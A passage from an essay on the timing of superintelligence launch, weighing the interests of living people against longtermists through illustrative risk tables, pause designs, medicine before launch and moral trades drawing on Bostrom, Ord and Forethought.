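| Part of the programme | Can later people undo it? | What living people lose if it waits fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Cures for diseases | Yes, they can stop using them | In many cases, their lives |
| Payments from the new wealth | Yes, in the next budget | Decades of higher income |
| Power stations on Earth | Mostly | Cheap energy |
| Permanent claims to other stars | No | Very little, apart from what they could sell the claims for |
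| The machine-enforced constitution | No | Whatever peace and protection it would bring |

The nearest star beyond the sun is more than four light years away, and the nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so postponing claims to them for fifty years takes little from anyone now alive. If people released the first three items immediately and held back the last two, most of the complaint about delay would disappear.

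In an earlier example, the patient person lost 10 by waiting for a benefit worth 200, and the impatient person lost 140. If nine-tenths of the benefit came at once, they would lose only 1 and 14. The impatient person who expects later choosers to improve things values leaving the choice open at 7.5, which is less than the 14 she would lose, so she would still rather act now. She would prefer to leave the choice open if about 95 per cent of the benefit could come at once.

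This does not help people who fear value drift. The patient person among them would still lose 23.75 by leaving the constitution to later generations, even if every cure arrived tomorrow.

The parts may also be hard to separate in practice. Anyone who controls the superintelligence and wants the constitution has a reason to offer the constitution and the medicine together, since people will accept a great deal in return for a cure. Life-extending medicine also poses some risk to future options. Death has removed many rulers whom nobody could vote out, so a society with such medicine would need another way to remove them.

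A bigger problem is that the settlement programme starts with a system that reliably does what people tell it. Before anyone has such a system, launching superintelligence may itself be the irreversible step, yet many of the cures may depend on launching it. If people held off, they could have only the benefits that weaker or more specialised AI can provide.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

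If people can't avoid the dangerous step, they can still choose when to be careful. Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. The first lasts until developers have a system capable of superintelligence, and the second is a deliberate pause before they use it widely.

During the first phase, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work later. Once the real system exists, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails as they slowly increase its abilities, and build oversight into it. The system might also help with their research. Bostrom expects the resulting burst of progress to last little more than a year. After the easier problems are solved, he expects several years of moderate progress, followed by slow basic research.

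He doesn't claim to know the rates. This table uses invented rates for a system with a 50 per cent launch risk when it first becomes available.

| Time after the system exists | Yearly fall in launch risk | Risk at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| First three months | 90% | 28% |
| Next year | 50% | 14% |
| Next five years | 10% | 8% |
| After that | 1% | Falls very slowly |

With steady progress of 10 per cent a year, the average existing person would wait 9.4 years and accept a risk of 18.6 per cent. With the rates in the table, he would wait only 15 months and accept a lower risk of 14 per cent. After that, another year of work would lose more years of expected life than it saved. For this reason, Bostrom's own calculations, which cover a wide range of starting risks and speeds, often give a best pause of months or a few years.

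The patient longtermist, who would wait 38 years with steady progress, now waits just over six years. The gap between the two shrinks from 28 years to five. If existing people die at the more realistic rate of 1 per cent a year, the gap disappears, because both want to launch when the five years of moderate progress end.

They agree mainly because waiting longer would achieve little. The longtermist still accepts a risk of about 8 per cent, nearly nine times what she would accept with steady progress. Her date also depends heavily on how slowly the risk falls in the final period. If safety work cut the risk by 2 per cent a year in that period instead of 1, she would wait another 28 years.

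Bostrom also finds that it can be worth hurrying through the first phase, because a year's delay means as many deaths in either phase and launch risk falls faster just after the real system exists. But people who hurry give up some safety work now for a pause that might never happen. If the leading developer is only three months ahead and its competitors won't stop, the pause ends with the risk at 28 per cent instead of 14. Hurrying would then have brought a dangerous launch closer without delivering most of the safety expected from the pause.

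The length of a fixed pause also doesn't depend on what researchers learn during it. In another of Bostrom's models, the new system's risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40 per cent. A pass lowers that average to about 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent.

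The best plan is then a rule for responding to the test results. This seems fairer than a date one side picked in advance, because impatient people get an early launch if the system keeps passing the tests and cautious people get more time if it keeps failing. The two sides would still disagree about how low the risk must be. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results, and that regulators could struggle to write precise enough safety standards into law.

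### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some apply mainly to early or long pauses. If people pause too early and it seems to achieve nothing, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively once the pause ends, and society will have had less practice with weaker systems. A long pause would also prolong the dangers from existing AI, and it could cause a recession, which might make people see the world as a fight over limited resources.

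A short, late pause reduces these problems, but some others remain. Rivals might still cheat, or a national-security exemption might move the work into the military. The campaign for a pause can also backfire. Regulators might add paperwork without making anyone safer, and if governments ignore a warning and no disaster follows, they may not listen to the next one.

Whether a pause is a good idea depends partly on how likely it is to backfire. Suppose that a two-year pause cuts a 50 per cent launch risk by ten percentage points if it works and raises it by fifteen if it backfires. At actual death rates, existing people gain from a pause of that length if it lowers the risk by at least 0.6 points on average, so they should want this one as long as the chance of backfiring is below about 38 per cent. Someone who thinks that government bans usually go wrong could reasonably oppose it, even if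 she cares as much about safety as its supporters do.

### Medicine before the launch

Better medicine before the launch would directly reduce what existing people lose by waiting. The table shows how long it would be best for them to wait if their death rate changed immediately, again with a 50 per cent launch risk that falls by 10 per cent a year. The first person has no time preference and expects life after launch to be longer but no better. The second has a time preference (ρ) of 3 per cent and expects life after launch to be twice as good.

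| Yearly death rate before launch | First person waits | Second person waits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (doubled) | 4.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's rate) | 9.4 years | 6.7 years |
| 1.25% (halved) | 15.3 years | 9.5 years |
| 0.25% (a tenth) | 32 years | 13.2 years |
| Zero | For ever | 14.5 years |

If the death rate halved, the first person would wait about six years longer, which would close roughly a fifth of the gap between him and the longtermist. The gap would close completely only if the death rate fell to about 0.17 per cent, a fifteenth of what it was. The second person would not wait as long as the longtermist even if nobody died, because she is impatient for a better life as well as a longer one.

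The medicine doesn't have to be available today, because people can plan around improvements they see coming. If everyone knew that deaths would halve on a certain date less than 12 years away, the first person would wait about 15 years before launching. If the date were later, he would do better to launch after 9.4 years, without the medicine.

Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence will cut deaths quickly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He thinks a large change in death rates around that time would more probably be an increase, caused for example by new biological weapons or a war over the technology. Higher death rates would justify a shorter pause, as the first row of the table shows.

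Who gets the medicine matters too. If deaths halved only in rich countries, people there would want to wait 15 years, while people elsewhere would still want to launch after nine years. The early benefits would then have created a conflict between rich and poor, who had previously agreed.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) start from the hope of a "widely appealing and inclusive" future. They want humanity to reach its full potential eventually, but they also want progress to come soon enough for people alive now to enjoy some of its benefits. They accept that how to balance these aims depends on a person's values. Sharing early medical advances widely would help people alive now without giving up much of humanity's long-term potential.

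### Could the two sides make a deal?

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes exchanges that people can make because their moral views differ. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

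Different attitudes to time create similar opportunities. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill mention groups that want resources soon, perhaps to help people alive today, and groups that don't mind when they get them. Suppose two such groups each have 50 units of resources today and will each get another 50 in fifty years. One has a ρ of 3 per cent and the other has a ρ of 0.1 per cent. If the impatient group trades its 50 later units for 30 of the patient group's units today, it gains 31 per cent by its own standards and the patient group gains 18 per cent by its own.

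This would probably satisfy both groups, but it wouldn't give them equal influence over the distant future. The patient group would own all the later resources, on top of any advantage it gets from being able to hold out in negotiations.

Longtermists could also offer to fund medical treatments in exchange for a later launch. In the running example, a launch after 9.4 years gives the average living person about 910 expected years. If longtermists paid for treatments that immediately halved the death rate, that person could wait about 36 years for the launch and still expect 910. The longtermists would get almost the date they want, and the living person would be no worse off on average.

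Ord describes two kinds of trust that such deals need. Each side has to believe that the other will do what it promised, and that it wouldn't have done it without the deal. If the treatments were coming regardless, the living person would do better to take them and launch after 15 years, for about 1,055 expected years. Ord thinks the second kind of trust is very hard to establish, since people often don't know what they themselves would have done.

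Even the first kind is difficult over 36 years, because people who had already received the medicine could vote to launch early. Ord suggests inspections, or money that a party forfeits if it breaks the deal, but losing money may not deter someone who expects another 1,400 years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable. That would solve the problem of trust, but a contract that nobody could break or revise would be a form of lock-in.

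A simpler trade avoids most of these difficulties. Ord imagines two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000 to opposite sides of a gun control campaign. They realise that their gifts would cancel out, so both give to Oxfam instead. Two people about to donate for and against an AI pause could likewise both fund medical research instead. The website Repledge tried to match political donors like this before the 2012 US election, but it closed before arranging any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

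Deals can also encourage bad behaviour. Ord worries that a man who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay him to stop. Similarly, a company might threaten to launch early so that others will pay it to delay. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value.

### When to make the deal

Option preservation suggests postponing large bargains until people know more, but Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that some deals are possible only while the future is uncertain. Suppose that two countries have equal chances of winning control of all the resources in space, and that each values its share at the square root of the percentage it holds, so extra resources matter less and less. An even chance of getting everything is worth 5 to each country (half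 of √100), while a guaranteed half is worth about 7 (√50). Both should agree now to share, because once one country has won, it will have no selfish reason to do so.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes how, without early deals, one power might pull ahead and leave the losers with nothing. The opposite danger is that people sign away enormous resources before they understand what they are doing. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* therefore suggests requiring people to show that they understand the terms, and limiting the fraction of future resources they can stake. With a limit of 10 per cent, for example, most future resources would stay uncommitted.

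In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give another reason to bargain early. Some people can get most of what they want from a modest amount of ordinary goods. Once they have those goods, they may turn to aims that more resources can always further, and will then be harder to satisfy. So future-focused people may be able to win their agreement now by offering them fairly little. The outcome also depends on who takes part. If a few people hold all the power, or a majority can ban whatever it doesn't care about, the old and sick may have nothing to bargain with.

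### People who die first

No bargain can fully compensate someone who dies before the benefits arrive. In the deal that exchanges medicine for a 36-year wait, the average person loses nothing, but about 36 per cent of those alive at the start die before the launch. With a launch after 9.4 years and no medicine, about 21 per cent would have died first. In a population of 8 billion, the deal therefore means about 1.2 billion more people die before the launch.

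If launching today carried a 50 per cent risk, it would give a man with one year to live about 700 expected years. A longtermist who wants him to wait could offer him money, better care or help for his children, and he might accept if he cares more about his children than about himself. But to compensate him for his own loss, she would have to make his last year about 700 times as good as an ordinary one.

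Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn briefly mention cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later technology can revive them. In principle it could compensate even the dead, because a successful launch might bring them back. The chance that cryonics would work is unknown. If everyone who died were frozen and 5 per cent of them could eventually be revived, the wait that is best for existing people would lengthen by only about half a year.

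### Dates that keep moving

A fixed end date would at least limit what people lose by waiting. Someone who can accept a twenty-year ban on claims in space may reasonably refuse one that lasts until philosophers agree. But each group in power may find its own reasons to renew the ban, as Bostrom fears for the launch itself. If every renewal has an 80 per cent chance of passing, a twenty-year ban will last a hundred years on average, with about a one-in-three chance of lasting longer.

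The same people may also keep changing their minds. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Steady discounting could explain her hesitation only if she discounted the future at about 50 per cent a minute. A government might likewise be sincerely willing to launch in ten years, but postpone the launch when the day comes.

Renewing a pause isn't always procrastination, though, and is sensible if the system has just failed three safety tests. A better rule would let a pause lapse unless its supporters can show what they learned during it and what they expect to learn from extending it. This would at least make it harder to renew a pause in which nothing was learned.

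The voting rule matters too. A minority can prolong the wait if ending it requires a supermajority, and can end the wait if renewing it requires one. A simple majority is a reasonable compromise, although the young may outvote the old. An end date will achieve little if a separate law requires a large supermajority for any irreversible step, because a minority could still block those steps after the wait ends.

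An expiry date for a ban on space claims creates a danger even if everyone respects it. Governments and companies would prepare for the date, and the first to act once the ban ended might claim the most. Before then, countries would need to agree on rules for making claims, even if only temporary ones.

### Publishing the assumptions

Since no choice of weights is neutral, an authority that delays a launch could at least publish the ones it used. Bostrom's paper is a good example. He states three discount rates, 1.5, 3 and 5 per cent, and shows results for a life after launch that is twice or ten times as good as life before it. He also says that his measure of how quickly extra years lose value comes from research in health economics. A reader who disagrees can change a number and see how the results change.

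For the running example, his formula gives these waits:

| Pure time preference | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 3% | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

All six waits fall within about five years of each other, which could make the choice look less controversial than it is. All six leave out future people, and including them can add decades. An authority should therefore publish its discount rate and whose interests it includes, and show the date that follows from each view. Otherwise an official could get almost any date she wanted by choosing whose interests to count without disclosing that choice.

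Bostrom notes that limits on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws against layoffs would all probably slow AI somewhat, even if governments adopted them for other reasons. Estimates of those delays should be included with the other published figures. A woman waiting for a cure could then see how much each policy was likely to delay it, and challenge the reasons for the policy while she still had time.
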